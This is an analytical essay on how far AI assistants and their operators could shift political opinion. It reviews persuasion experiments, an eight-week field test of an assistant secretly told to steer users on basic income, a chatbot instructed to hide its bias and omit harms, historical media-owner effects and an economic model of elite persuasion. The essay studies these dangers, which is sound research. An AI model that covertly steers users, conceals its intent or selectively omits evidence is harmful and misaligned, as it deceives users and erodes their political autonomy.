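### Changing minds and prompting action

An elite that wants to win a vote needs people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign by entering their name and email address on a separate page. Those who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral conversation. In a second experiment, with newer models and different instructions, the difference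 was 19.7 points.

The versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. The 95% interval around the first runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is possible. Other results add support for a difference between the two effects. How much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87) but had no clear relation to the effect on signing (−0.15). The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at producing signatures, with 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies and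 21.2 for asking people to plan when and how they would act.

This may be because the two effects occur in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, and signatures came mainly from those who already had. Facts give unconvinced people the reasons they lack, while supporters already have reasons and need a push to act now. Campaigns have long treated persuasion and mobilization as separate jobs for much the same reason.

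Facts may still prompt some actions. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. Facts about what an action will accomplish could affect people differently from facts about the issue. But the researchers did not compare this instruction with any other, so Claude might have raised as much without it.

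An operator might find it easier to affect an election by mobilizing voters than by changing their opinions. It could encourage only the users on one side to vote, and each reminder would look harmless. But the petition results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because signing took a minute and came right after the conversation, whereas a voter may have to remember weeks later and then travel to a polling station. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later.

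### Skill and audience

The *Science* experiments suggest that small models can also persuade people well, so this ability is not limited to the companies that own the largest ones. With the reward model choosing its replies, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and none of these studies compared a small model from 2026 with the best closed ones. But persuasiveness grows so slowly with size that a small model with good post-training should be nearly as persuasive.

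The small model relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions. A campaign copying the method would need similar data, although it could probably build the reward model from an open-weight model. Such data is hard to get. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most transcripts from the debater experiments, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Operators have far more conversations, but their users rarely report what they thought before and after.

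Operators can also decide whom their models will help. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a campaign rely on the same AI, its supplier could favor one side by choosing which positions the model will argue for. A campaign that was refused could use an open-weight model instead, though its messages would probably be a few points less persuasive.

The operator's lasting advantage is the size of its audience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign gets 10,000 people to discuss the rent cap with its own AI and raises support among them by 12 percentage points, gaining 1,200 supporters. An operator with ten million users would gain as many by raising support among them by 0.012 points, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. A modest slant in a popular assistant could therefore win more supporters than a brilliant argument that few people hear.

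### Paid participants

The main weakness of these experiments is that researchers paid people to have the conversation. In the *Science* experiments, participants could collect their fee after two rounds of messages, but they stayed for seven on average. People therefore seem willing to continue a political discussion with an AI once it has started. But the fee got them to start, and a tenant who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet has no such reason to discuss housing policy.

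The participants mostly heard one side, while voters also hear opposing arguments from neighbours and rival campaigns. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory.

For these reasons, the results are better treated as an upper limit on what one open argument can do than as a forecast for an election. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment in which an assistant brought in its arguments only when the subject came up naturally. It concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and sees no evidence that the effects carry over to the real world.

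The experiments also provide little evidence about steering that users don't notice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A participant who hears 37 claims in favour of a policy can usually tell which side the AI is on, but a tenant can't tell from a balanced-looking answer that leaves out two studies.

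## Does hidden steering work in everyday use?

An operator that wanted to turn its users against a rent cap without their noticing would have to wait until housing came up and then slip in a remark, because it could not expect ten minutes of their full attention. Velez and colleagues built an assistant that worked this way, tested it for eight weeks in August and September 2026, and found a small effect. No other experiment has come as close to showing whether a company could secretly change its users' political views.

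### An assistant with a private goal

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a new assistant with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to it. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

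The team then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 people, it added confidential instructions to the system prompt for the model to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income. The model could do this only when a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. A second group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. The other 632 also kept it, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued against their view at length. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

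Basic income was a deliberately easy target. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it, since Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

The table shows how far people moved in the direction the AI argued, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the hypothetical vote, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes and anything else as a no.

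| | Eight weeks of hidden steering | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to hidden steering. People answered the questions moments after the overt conversation, but possibly weeks after the assistant's last quiet remark. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. In the *Science* experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the overt effect would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, still four times the effect of hidden steering.

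The researchers also asked one question about basic income every week. None of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect, and there was no clear upward trend. This is some evidence against the idea that small nudges steadily add up, although a single weekly survey could easily have missed an effect as small as the final one.

### What one percentage point would mean

Suppose 50 million people voted on basic income and hidden steering raised support by 1 percentage point. There would be 500,000 more yes votes and 500,000 fewer no votes, so the margin would change by a million votes, which is more than the winning margin in many elections.

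But the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 800,000 fewer yes votes to 1.85 million more, so the data are compatible with a large gain, no effect or a loss. The illustration also assumes that all 50 million voters use the same assistant about as often as people who were paid to use it. If only a fifth of them did, the gain would be 100,000 yes votes.

The result on the attitude scale is firmer because the scale combines three questions and captures small changes of opinion. It passed the preregistered test, which checked only whether views had moved in the intended direction, but the lower end of its interval is very close to zero. A small real effect is therefore more likely than none, but the experiment cannot show how many votes it would change. The researchers would have needed about 37,000 people in the final comparison, instead of 2,566, to have an 80% chance of detecting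 a true effect of 1 percentage point.

### Few openings and brief remarks

People in the steered group held 92,308 conversations, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them. Although the researchers added economics news and suggested topics partway through, 40% of the group never saw a mention. Most other political subjects would have been harder for an operator to raise because fewer conversations were about them. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations and economic problems 1.8%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04%, or about one in 2,500, for abortion.

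Rarity does not fully explain the small effect. Some mentions were too balanced to count as persuasion, because the model often conceded the benefits of basic income before criticizing it. Steering raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side. If steering affected only those people, the average effect of 0.034 SD across the whole group implies an effect on them of only about 0.07 SD (0.034 / 0.51).

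That is still only a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. The overall gap between the two methods is about tenfold. A factor of two comes from people who never saw the remarks, and the remaining factor of five comes from how little the remarks affected those who did.

The remarks were short. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. They also appeared in answers about something else, so users had little reason to think about them. Time may have mattered too. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD for those the arguments reached. This suggests that part of the effect fades within days, although the researchers ran the analysis after the fact on a self-selected group.

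Velez and colleagues also found no sign that more exposure would have made the steering more effective. They used each person's earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but steering worked no better on the top third. This is weak evidence, because if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

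### When the user raises the subject

When a tenant asks an assistant whether a rent cap is a good idea, the question itself gives the assistant a chance to steer them. A smaller test from the same project is closer to this situation. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with one of two versions of the assistant, assigned at random. One version gave a balanced account of how social media affects mental health. The other had instructions to argue that the effects are good, leave out harms unless the user mentioned them, search for favourable studies and never reveal its bias.

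The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 SD further than the balanced one. This difference was five times the effect of the hidden remarks about basic income and nearly half the effect of the overt conversation. It fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on one belief lasted longer, and eight weeks after the test, people who had used the one-sided version were still less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful.

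The researchers did not preregister this test, and they paid people to bring up the topic. Still, the test suggests that once people are discussing the topic, an assistant can shift their views by selecting evidence, without stating a position. How much influence an operator could gain this way depends on how many users ask about politics.

### How often people bring politics to chatbots

People seldom ask chatbots how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. Of the American conversations in Claude's consumer app, about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms.

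The share of conversations about politics rises sharply as a vote approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported that elections accounted for just over 1% of use in the final weeks of the 2024 campaign. The 2024 figure also includes use through the company's interface for software developers, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

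Surveys count people instead of conversations, and their numbers look much larger. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September and found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Ten percent of American adults is more than 25 million people. This is compatible with Anthropic's one in 10,000, because someone may have hundreds of conversations with an assistant between elections and use only one of them to choose a candidate.

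Most people still get political information from sources other than chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey from March 2026, about 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with letting AI help them choose a candidate. In May, the polling firm Change Research found that 15% of respondents were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*.

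People who ask AI for voting advice mostly want it on obscure contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures. Before a local school board election, the persuasion researcher David Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum, asked an AI which candidates best matched his values and used the answer to choose (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his choices. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* cites a New York Times report about voters across the country who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out.

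Conditions favour hidden steering when voters ask an AI system about a local measure. They often know little about the measure and may not hear much about it from anyone else. Many ask shortly before they vote, so the effect has little time to fade.

### Whether users notice

People in the steered group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them than people using the ordinary assistant did. This difference is equal to one person in eight answering one point higher on the five-point scale, so most users probably noticed nothing. The overt conversation raised the same rating by 1.55 SD. Steered users were also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (0.11 SD for both).

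They trusted the assistant about as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages, though the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay in the study. Ordinary users could leave more easily, but they might also be less alert than the participants, who knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people toward sponsored products. Only 22.3% reported any bias, and the share fell to 14.6% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. People may watch more carefully for political bias than for advertising, but neither experiment suggests that most users would quickly notice an operator's steering. The operator faces a greater risk from a few suspicious users telling everyone else.

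A public accusation of bias would weaken hidden steering but not stop it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's leaders. This warning cut persuasion by 28%. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, but 22.1% still gave up their original belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who weren't warned.

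Users seem to react more to learning that a chatbot is trying to persuade them than to learning that it is AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot moved people by 13.1 points when it was labeled as AI and 12.6 points when it was not, although nearly everyone remembered seeing the label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce the effect. An operator that steers users secretly withholds the information that would put them on guard.

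Arguing more forcefully would make an operator's motive easier to see. Velez and colleagues took messages that had led their assistant to mention basic income and generated openly persuasive replies. They scored these and the assistant's original replies with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The original, subtler reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. An operator that argues harder may therefore persuade more of the people who stay but lose more of its audience.

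### Trust that grows with use

Users in the main experiment had used the assistant for only a month when the steering began. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of repeated contact over a shorter period. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

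People felt closer to the model with each session and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness rose at about the same rate with all three versions. After the first session, people with the two personalised versions were less willing to take advice than those whose model had no information about them, perhaps because it felt intrusive for an unfamiliar model to have so much. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert.

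This supports Barnes's idea that an assistant gains trust through regular contact, and suggests that an operator does not need detailed notes about its users for this to happen. But trusting a model's advice about a difficult sister is different from adopting its political views. In the basic income experiment, the views of people who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and those of the others by 0.021 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

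### Conditions the experiment left out

The most obvious gap in the evidence is people who use AI companions. Their attachment to the companion and their daily conversations with it would probably make hidden steering more effective. The companion's tendency to agree with them would make it less effective, at least when the operator wants to change their minds.

Longer use would expose more people to steering, since the share who had seen a mention was still rising when the experiment ended, but it would not necessarily shift each person's attitudes much further. Suppose attitudes fade as they did in the social media test, where 58% of the shift survived three weeks, and the assistant finds an opportunity to steer about every three weeks, slightly more often than it did for the average participant. With *r* = 0.58, the formula for repeated conversations, *δ*/(1 − *r*), gives a total effect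 that levels off at about 2.4 times that of one remark, even after years of steering. The total would be much higher if trust slowed the fading or made later remarks more persuasive, but nobody has measured either over years.

The researchers changed only the system prompt. Post-training for persuasion would probably make each argument more effective, as it did in the single-conversation experiments. But everyday conversations offer few chances to persuade, and post-training would do less to change that unless the operator also trained the model to lead conversations toward politics. Users would be more likely to notice a model that did this.

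Unlike the remarks about basic income, an omission adds nothing to the assistant's answer that could seem out of place. It might be harder to notice and more effective, as the social media test suggests, although that test combined omission with open argument for one side. However, an omission can only influence people who ask about the subject or something close to it.

An operator could also give its assistant a general ideological slant instead of having it promote a single policy. The slant could then affect many more conversations, and a user might absorb a consistent outlook from answers about history, business and family life. But people are more firmly attached to their party and ideology than to an opinion on basic income, so each answer would probably move them less. Velez and colleagues add that a slant across many topics gives outside auditors more chances to find it.

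Agents could affect politics without persuading anyone. If a tenant asks an agent to read the news each morning, the operator can decide how often rent caps come up and no longer has to wait for the tenant to raise the subject. A voter who photographs a ballot and copies down the assistant's choices has voted as it suggested, whether or not their opinions changed. Delegating tasks like these would probably increase the effect of hidden steering, especially in contests that voters know little about, although a user may notice an unwelcome choice on a ballot more easily than a slant in an explanation.

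## What influence have owners of earlier media had?

No experiment has followed people through years of using one company's assistant; the field experiment on basic income lasted eight weeks. Owners of newspapers, radio stations and television channels have kept their audiences for decades, so studies of those media are the best available evidence on long exposure. People who watch a conservative channel are often conservative already, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance circumstances, such as a hill or a cable contract, determined who could receive a channel.

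### Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Cable systems had limited room, and companies in neighbouring towns added the channel in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how 9,256 towns voted in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. The Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox by 2000 than in those that did not. Voting in the two groups of towns had not been diverging before the channel existed, so the difference is less likely to be a coincidence.

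They estimate that Fox gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000. That is a small number in a presidential election, but George W. Bush won the presidency that year by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox did not cover, so the channel seems to have changed viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of Bush. The operator of an AI system might hope to do the same by slanting its answers on many subjects.

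Most people in these towns never watched Fox, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Economists calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their vote among those who saw the message and did not already agree with it. If turnout stays the same, the rate is Δ*v* / (Δ*e* × (1 − *v*₀)), where Δ*v* is the change in the party's vote share, Δ*e* is the change in the share of people who watch, and *v*₀ is the party's vote share without the channel. If viewing rose by 10 percentage points and the party's vote share by 0.5 points in an evenly divided town, the persuasion rate would be 10%. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the rate for Fox at 3–8% when they counted everyone who had watched in the past week, and at 11–28% when they counted only people who had watched for at least half an hour at a time.

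Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places this study had counted as lacking Fox did have it. With better data, the original method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points. They also used channel numbers as a new natural experiment. People watch a channel more if it is number 25 than if it is number 65, and Fox's number depended largely on when each cable company had a free slot. A typical difference in position led people to watch Fox for about 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it changed. Extra minutes of MSNBC, the liberal rival, had no clear effect.

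Martin and Yurukoglu then modeled how viewers choose channels and how their opinions change as a result. In their model, removing Fox would have reduced the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew as Fox's audience grew and its coverage moved further right. The later estimates are much less certain than the first, because nearly every cable system carried Fox by then and the researchers had no comparable places without it.

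According to the same model, Fox would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. An owner can evidently give up some of the audience for the sake of a political line, or at least misjudge what the audience wants. Newspaper owners seem less inclined to use their outlets politically. Martin and Yurukoglu cite earlier research in which the owner's party hardly affected a newspaper's slant.

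### Russian television and German radio

NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government during Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. About three quarters of the population could receive it, and reception depended largely on where transmitters happened to stand. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) found that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

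This is more than ten times the effect of Fox in 2000. Where NTV was missing, every national channel people could watch supported the government, so the result also shows roughly how much the government gained from having no competing channel. Lack of choice was probably not the only reason the effect was so large, since the government's party was a few months old and few voters can have been firmly attached to it. But DellaVigna and Kaplan found the same pattern within the United States, where Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels.

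German radio is a rare case in which control of a medium passed to the opposite side while its audience stayed much the same. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with and without good reception. While the Weimar government broadcast news in its own favour, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with good reception. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations began to broadcast for the Nazis, and within a few weeks, by the March election, radio was winning them votes.

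Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But even though the dictatorship controlled every station, radio's influence depended on what listeners already believed. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history, and they backfired where it had been weak.

### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

The longest-running evidence comes from Mediaset, Silvio Berlusconi's television network. Berlusconi built it in the early 1980s by buying local stations and their transmitters. About half of Italians could receive it clearly by 1985, and nearly all could by 1990. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared similar municipalities that got the signal a few years apart because of the terrain. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party, Forza Italia, won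 a vote share about 1 percentage point higher where Mediaset had arrived early. The advantage lasted through five elections, until 2008.

The channels carried no news until 1991. In the mid-1980s, light entertainment filled 63% of their airtime and films 27%. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first got the channels before age 10 or after 55, the groups that watched the most television. Older viewers grew attached to the network and later watched its newscasts, which strongly favoured Berlusconi. Those who had watched as children did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and took less interest in politics, and Berlusconi's simple language appealed to such voters.

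The older viewers are the closest historical parallel to the worry about companion AI. According to his associates, Berlusconi had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993, and by then he already had an audience that liked his channels and watched them every day. The children are weaker evidence of an owner's power. Early television changed these voters in a way that helped Berlusconi for a while, but in 2013 the same municipalities gave extra support to the Five Star Movement, a rival populist party he did not control.

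### Feeds and search results

Social media companies decide the order in which users see content, most of which the companies did not write. In 2020 Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of these users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithm. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side by about a third. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) had people leave the platforms altogether before the vote.

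In the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the platform without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

| What the researchers changed | Duration | Effect on political views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram algorithms off (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | No significant change |
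| A third less like-minded content on Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | 3 months | No measurable change on eight measures |
| No Facebook (Allcott and colleagues) | 6 weeks | Possibly fewer votes for Trump, but short of the preregistered threshold |
| X algorithm on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD to the right |
| X algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | No significant change |

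On individual questions, people who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, but they did not change their party. The algorithm showed users about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed did and less than half as many posts from news organizations. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they turned it off. This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect on the political views of users on X, Facebook or Instagram. The findings about switching to the algorithm come from only the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may react differently from others.

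If influence outlasts its cause in this way, forcing an operator to remove a slant from its assistant might not undo the change in users' views. Assistants have no exact equivalent of following an activist, but a user might keep reading a website that the assistant recommended.

The Facebook results are only partly reassuring. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but they could easily have missed one as small as the 0.034 SD shift that hidden steering produced in the eight-week AI experiment. Political content was also just 6.9% of what the typical user saw, and the Meta researchers tested feeds designed to hold attention, not to favour a candidate.

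The X experiment shows that the way a feed ranks posts can change political views, whatever the reason for the ranking. It does not prove that Musk ordered a conservative slant. Gauthier and colleagues note that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, under different owners. In another experiment they cite, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down within X's feed, which changed how people felt about the other party.

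Search engines also influence people through the order of their results. In the best-known experiments, the psychologist Robert Epstein and a colleague gave undecided voters a mock search engine that ranked pages favourable to one candidate first. This shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. Because these were single sessions with undecided people, the shift is more comparable to the effect of one AI conversation than to a forecast for an election. Researchers studying the real Google have mostly examined whether it confines people to views they already hold, and Gauthier and colleagues report little evidence of this.

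### Differences between an assistant and a channel

People choose a news channel partly for its politics. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's data, 37.5% of Fox viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else, so much of Fox's audience already agreed with it. People choose an AI assistant for other reasons, such as being good with spreadsheets or coming with their phone. Its operator therefore has a politically mixed audience, as Mediaset did, with many more people it could convert. Channel numbers had a measurable effect on what Americans watched, and being the default assistant on a phone could matter at least as much. But users of a slanted assistant can still watch television, search the web, talk to neighbours or download one of several other assistants. This puts the operator in a position closer to Fox's in a town with many channels than to the Russian government's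 in areas without NTV.

Fox News's slant was obvious to anyone who watched, and the channel soon had a reputation for being conservative. Voters who fully allowed for this should have stopped being persuaded, yet DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. An owner can influence people without secrecy. Secrecy would still help an AI operator, but it would limit the operator to slipping in a sentence or two, whereas Fox could argue openly and at length.

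The privacy of conversations with an AI assistant is a clearer advantage for its operator. When a channel attacks a rent cap, the cap's supporters can record the programme, correct it and demand time to reply, but they cannot reply to an argument that an assistant made to one tenant. Social media feeds are already hard for outsiders to see. To find out what X was showing people, Gauthier and colleagues had to persuade several hundred participants to install software that saved the posts in their feeds, and they could not be sure that X had not changed its algorithm during the study.

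Unlike a broadcaster, which sends everyone the same programme, an assistant can give each user a different answer. In the experiments on single conversations, personal details made arguments only slightly more persuasive, but the German case suggests that an operator could also use those details to choose whom to influence. Nazi radio could not avoid reaching the listeners it repelled. An operator could steer only the users who seemed receptive and give everyone else a fair answer, which would avoid the backlash and many of the complaints.

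An AI operator's greatest disadvantage compared with a media owner is that it has less control over the choice of subject. An editor can lead with immigration every night for a year, and a feed can put it at the top of the screen, but an assistant mostly responds to questions, and people seldom ask about politics. News digests, suggested topics and agents that select what someone reads would give the operator some of an editor's power. An assistant that used them heavily would be a news channel in most respects.

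The hours people spend with an assistant could make up for some of this. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that many of the small effects in earlier research came from minutes a week of television. Influence almost certainly does not grow in proportion to time. If it did, the 0.3 points that Martin and Yurukoglu found for 2.5 minutes of Fox a week would become about 17 points for someone who spent 20 minutes a day with a companion. But those 2.5 minutes were mostly about politics, and each further minute probably changes fewer minds, since the people who are easiest to persuade move first.

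A more cautious estimate applies persuasion rates to the 10% of American adults in AP-NORC's survey who had used AI to decide whom to vote for, or planned to. Suppose that all of them voted, half did not already support the side an operator favoured, and a slanted assistant persuaded that half at the same rate as Fox. The favoured side would gain between 0.15 and 0.4 percentage points at the lower rates, and between 0.55 and 1.4 at the higher ones. One company's assistant would produce only part of that gain, because many of these voters use other companies' assistants. The gain would be enough to decide a close election, as Fox may have done in 2000, but much smaller than the 8.9-point difference between Russians with and without an independent channel.

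## What would an elite gain from shaping opinion cheaply?

A ruling group in a democracy usually needs majority support for its policies, and it has long been able to shape that support to some extent through schools and mass media. In 2025 the economist Nadav Kunievsky published a mathematical model of what such a group would do if AI made persuasion much cheaper. In the model, a single elite does best when the public is close to evenly divided, because it can then cheaply win a majority for either side whenever its interests change. Companies also have simpler reasons to influence public opinion, such as avoiding a regulation or selling a product, and there is more evidence for these motives.

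### Kunievsky's model

The model describes public opinion with one number, *p*, the share of people who support policy 1 over policy 0. In each period, the circumstances that Kunievsky calls the state of the world (*s*) determine which policy the elite wants. The elite wants policy 1 with probability *π* and policy 0 otherwise. An AI company, for example, might oppose licensing rules while it is catching up with a rival and favour them once it leads.

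The elite observes the state and moves support from *p* to a new level, *p*′. The majority at *p*′ then decides the policy. If the public is split evenly, the elite chooses. The elite gains *H* if it gets the policy it wants and nothing if it doesn't.

Moving opinion costs *c*(*p*′ − *p*). This cost is convex, meaning that each further point costs more than the one before. If the cost is *k* times the square of the change, moving opinion by 20 points costs four times as much as moving it by 10. Better persuasion technology lowers *k*. The elite also values the next period at only a fraction *β* of the present one. The total value of its position is therefore

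*V*ₛ(*p*) = max over *p*′ of { *R*(*s*, *p*′) − *c*(*p*′ − *p*) + *β*[*πV*₁(*p*′) + (1 − *π*)*V*₀(*p*′)] },

where *R* is *H* if the elite gets its policy and 0 otherwise.

### Why a single elite never moves away from an even split

Suppose support for policy 1 is above one half. Raising it further would cost something, leave today's policy unchanged and make it more expensive to switch to policy 0 later. Pushing it below one half would be wasteful, since the elite can already have policy 0 at exactly one half. The best choice therefore lies between the current level and one half. The same reasoning applies when support starts below one half.

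This argument only works if an even split is the best position for the future. Kunievsky proves that it is by working backwards from a final period. In that period, the elite gets *H* at no cost if the majority already agrees with it. Otherwise, it brings support to one half if doing so costs less than *H*. In both cases, starting closer to one half never leaves it worse off. In the period before, an elite that starts closer can copy the step of one that starts farther away, stopping if it reaches one half. It pays no more and ends up at least as close. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, and the result also holds when there is no final period.

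### A worked example

Let *H* = 1 and *β* = 0.9, with both states equally likely, and suppose 75% of people support the policy the elite wants now. The elite gets its policy today without doing anything, so only the next period, the last in this example, matters.

If *k* = 25, bringing support from 75% down to one half would cost 25 × 0.25², or 1.56, which is more than the policy is worth. An elite that leaves opinion alone will therefore get its way next period only if it still wants the same policy, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it moves support to *p*′ now, it can afford to switch sides later. Its future value, minus the cost of today's move, is then

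0.9 − *k*(0.75 − *p*′)² − 0.45*k*(*p*′ − 0.5)².

This is highest when *p*′ is about 0.67, where it equals roughly 0.9 − 0.0194*k*. With *k* = 25, the maximum is 0.415, which is less than 0.45, so the elite does nothing.

With *k* = 5, switching policy when support is at 75% would cost only 0.31, so leaving opinion alone is worth 0.759. Lowering support to about 67% is worth 0.803. The elite therefore spends 0.03 to weaken support for the policy it currently favours, because this cuts the cost of a later reversal from 0.31 to 0.15.

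The elite begins to divide people in advance once *k* falls below about 23. The gain from doing so peaks at 0.14 when *k* = 16. As *k* falls further, the gain shrinks to 0.04 at *k* = 5 and less than 0.01 at *k* = 1, because an elite that can change minds very easily has little need to prepare.

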